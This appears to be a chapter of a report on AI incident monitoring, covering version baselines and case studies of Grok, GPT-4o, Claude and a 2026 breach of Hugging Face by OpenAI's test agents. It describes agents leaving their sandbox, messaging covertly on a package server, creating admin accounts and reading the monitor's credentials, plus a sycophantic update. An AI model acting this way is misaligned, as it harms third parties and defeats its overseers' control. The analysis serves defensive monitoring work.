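The right-hand column works by creating an overlap between old and new measurements. Suppose version 2 of a model has an attack success rate of 2%. The developer then adopts a harder set of 400 attacks, on which version 3 scores 8%. On a chart, the rate seems to have quadrupled. If the developer also runs the harder set on version 2 and gets 10%, there is no sign that version 3 is worse. With 400 attacks, the fall from 10% to 8% could also be due to chance.

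The overlap doesn't give an exact comparison between versions 1 and 3. Multiplying the two changes makes version 3 appear 60% less vulnerable than version 1, but that figure holds only if the improvement on the easy attacks carried over in proportion to the hard ones. It is safer to show two separate lines that overlap at version 2.

The shop can create an overlap only while the old version is available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. When the provider announces a withdrawal date, the shop should immediately run any new attacks on the old version and store the complete replies, because it can grade them again later but can't produce more once the version is withdrawn.

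## What monitoring caught in reported incidents, and when

In a real incident, a company has only the signals it was already collecting, and somebody has to notice them, whereas researchers who give a model the same test twice choose the dates and the questions. Several AI companies have published accounts detailed enough to show which signals they had and how long they took to act.

Most of these accounts come from the company involved, which decides what to include. Companies also rarely publish incidents they stopped within minutes. The cases therefore help show how monitoring can fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

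### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

In a similar incident three months later, on 14 May, Grok began inserting remarks about violence against white South Africans into replies on unrelated subjects. Users noticed the same day. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on the 14th, bypassing the usual review. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

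A posture baseline would have helped more here than in any other case. A program that hashed the live prompt every minute and compared it with the approved version could have raised an alarm by 3:16, before anyone had to read a strange reply. Someone other than the employees who edit the prompt would have to hold the approved hash.

The same check would have done little to catch the problem in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI blamed an update to the bot's code, which was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The company had released the update itself, so staff would have expected the configuration to change. A behavioural test that ran a fixed set of hostile posts through the new version before release would have been more likely to reveal the problem. Afterwards, xAI removed the old code responsible and restructured the system.

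### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May, it reported that its standard evaluations and its trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured excessive agreement.

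A two-sample test would almost certainly have shown that the new version wrote differently from the old one, but most updates change how a model writes. OpenAI needed a specific measure, such as how often the model endorsed a user's false statement, with a recorded value for the previous version. Researchers had published tests of this kind before 2025, so the company could have had one at the time.

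The testers' unease was the only warning before release, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements. The company said it would add tests for excessive agreement, give testers' impressions more weight, and let a behavioural problem block a release even when the measurements look good.

### Faults in a small share of requests

In September 2025, Anthropic described three overlapping infrastructure faults that had lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until late in the month. It fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days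 after the fault began.

Anthropic's evaluations hadn't shown the decline that users reported. One reason it gave is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging over all requests would also have hidden the early fault. Suppose the model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones (both figures are invented). To detect a fall from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> with an 80% chance, each sample needs about

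$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points, and each sample would need about a million questions. A comparison between the two groups of servers would need about 80 from each.

A separate behavioural baseline for each group of servers would therefore have helped a lot. A posture check might have caught the problem even sooner, because it could have detected the misrouted requests without judging the answers. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

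### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had reduced safeguards. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and searched for the test's solutions.

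In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several signals that its staff or tools picked up before it knew about the breach.

| Date | Signal | Response | Time from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions none | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop | 14 days before |
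| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared server, where responders found an unauthorised user and changed settings | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

The agents had been leaving messages for one another on the shared server, which was meant only to supply them with software packages. Responders knew about the messages on 27 June, but OpenAI says that after the server failed, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. They had the server repaired, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

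OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The dates support Axios' stronger account, because on 27 June staff had identified real activity that nobody had approved and decided to let the run continue.

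### What a baseline could have shown OpenAI

A simple posture baseline would have been useful. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. Checking administrator accounts against an approved list every hour would have revealed the first extra account within an hour. The messages were just as easy to define as abnormal, because agents should not exchange any messages on a package server. The first message appeared on 12 May, 60 days before the breach.

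An earlier alarm might not have prevented the breach. On 5 July, OpenAI had this kind of evidence, including an unauthorised account, but still restarted the tests two days later. It had no rule at the time for when to stop the agents.

A learned baseline could have hidden the problem, because by June the message board was part of ordinary traffic. OpenAI found that its agents had learned to use improvised channels in rare cases during training.

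OpenAI measured the trend in agents' behaviour only afterwards, when it reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model involved. Agents had probed the systems around them more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A chart of the overall rate would have hidden that rise, much as a single average hid the changes in Kaplan's fine-tuned models.

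OpenAI's review also shows where monitoring could have concentrated. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Someone unaware of the breach could have guessed that an agent stuck on an impossible task might try something else, but only the later analysis showed how large the difference was.

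A baseline recorded on OpenAI's products would have been a poor guide to the models' behaviour in these tests. In preliminary experiments after the incident, their tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used for customers.

The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI's network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An organisation can't fully trust a monitoring tool's later readings if the agents it monitors can reach the tool's credentials.

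### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face itself found the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, a language model sorts the signals from the company's security tools, and several signals taken together revealed the attack.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server occurred at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. Detection therefore took less than about 58 hours.

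The agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A daily posture check would have had at most a 54% chance of running during that time. An hourly check would have run in time, provided its alarm reached somebody who could act.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of the later technical report, describes a failure at this stage. Several layers of the security system produced signals, but nobody connected them in time or raised their severity. This seems to contradict Hugging Face's first account, which credits the connection between signals. Both can be true if the connection came late.

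Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting system to call a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week. The attack took place largely over a weekend, so weekend cover was probably a weak point, though the company doesn't say so directly.

Hugging Face published its technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days. Its own platform logs weren't enough to reconstruct them, so it also used logs that the agents had left on an outside server. It retrieved those logs while stopping the attack.

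The logs were scattered and hard to read. According to noze, a simple search recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually found, because the agents had disguised their traffic. An operator could store all these logs and satisfy ETSI's logging requirement without being able to tell what had been taken.

Hugging Face first gave the attack data to commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. It advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident.

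A posture baseline helped with the clean-up. Hugging Face's published software packages matched their expected hashes, so it could tell customers that nobody had altered them. It also concluded that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. noze describes a shared internal account that had administrator rights because of a configuration mistake made years earlier. Any baseline recorded since then would have included the mistake, so to find it, somebody had to ask whether the account needed those rights.

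### How the two investigations met

On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

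OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents nine days after it began, and needed records from the victim, Hugging Face, to do so. If Hugging Face had not detected the breach itself, the credentials would still have been alarming, but OpenAI would have had less reason to connect them with a completed attack.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is setting minimum requirements for monitoring accounts, networks and control systems across its research environments. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic probes that test whether the alarms work.

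OpenAI also changed how it monitors what its models write as they reason. It had mostly monitored this text when its staff used models for coding. It has extended the monitoring to training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts trigger a call to someone at any hour. If the team can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects the team to pause the activity.

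OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the models often wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what had happened, so this incident is an easy test of them.

OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate with this claim. It reviewed millions of past runs, and even one false emergency alert per 10,000 harmless runs would produce 100 false alerts per million. Staff would have half an hour to clear each one and could come to treat the alerts as routine, as Axelsson feared would happen in network security.

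The rule about pausing might have made more difference than the new monitor. On 27 June, responders confirmed the activity was real, so they couldn't have dismissed the alert as false. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause the run two weeks before the breach. This is also hindsight, but it depends on an alert that OpenAI actually received.

### Comparing the delays

The table compares the main cases. The delays don't all measure the same thing, because some companies published when they fixed the problem but not when they first noticed it.

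| Case | Posture signal | Behavioural signal | Outside report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt differed from the approved one | Political remarks in unrelated replies | Users, the same day | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Changed code, but in xAI's own update | Extremist replies | Users | 16 hours until removal |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | None beyond the planned update | Testers' unease, with good test results | Users | About 3 days from full release to withdrawal |
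| Claude, August 2025 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | A decline that evaluations missed | Users, from early August | 30 days until the first fault was fixed |
| Hugging Face's detection, July 2026 | Signals from several security tools | Unusual activity on its servers | Not needed | Less than about 58 hours |
| OpenAI's tracing of the same attack | Unauthorised account and settings, 5 July | Message board and internet use, late May | Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days from the breach, 55 from the first sighting |

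Two other incidents of 2026 took longer to become known. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the company learned of it only in August, at least 44 days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had acted outside their scope in evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic may have detected this before disclosing it, so its delay may have been shorter than three months. For the Medicare case, the natural baseline would be a list of approved outside addresses, because checking the agents' connections against it could flag an unlisted government site on first contact.

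Detection delays in published cases are probably longer than usual. Suppose companies catch 95 incidents within an hour and publish none, then catch five after a week and publish all five. The typical published delay would be a week, but the typical actual delay would be under an hour. Published cases can also understate delays, because they leave out incidents that nobody has detected yet.

Outside reviewers can correct a company's account only for the period they examine. OpenAI brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the sighting in May, the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the discovery on 19 and 20 July, so OpenAI is still the main source for most of what it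 knew and when.
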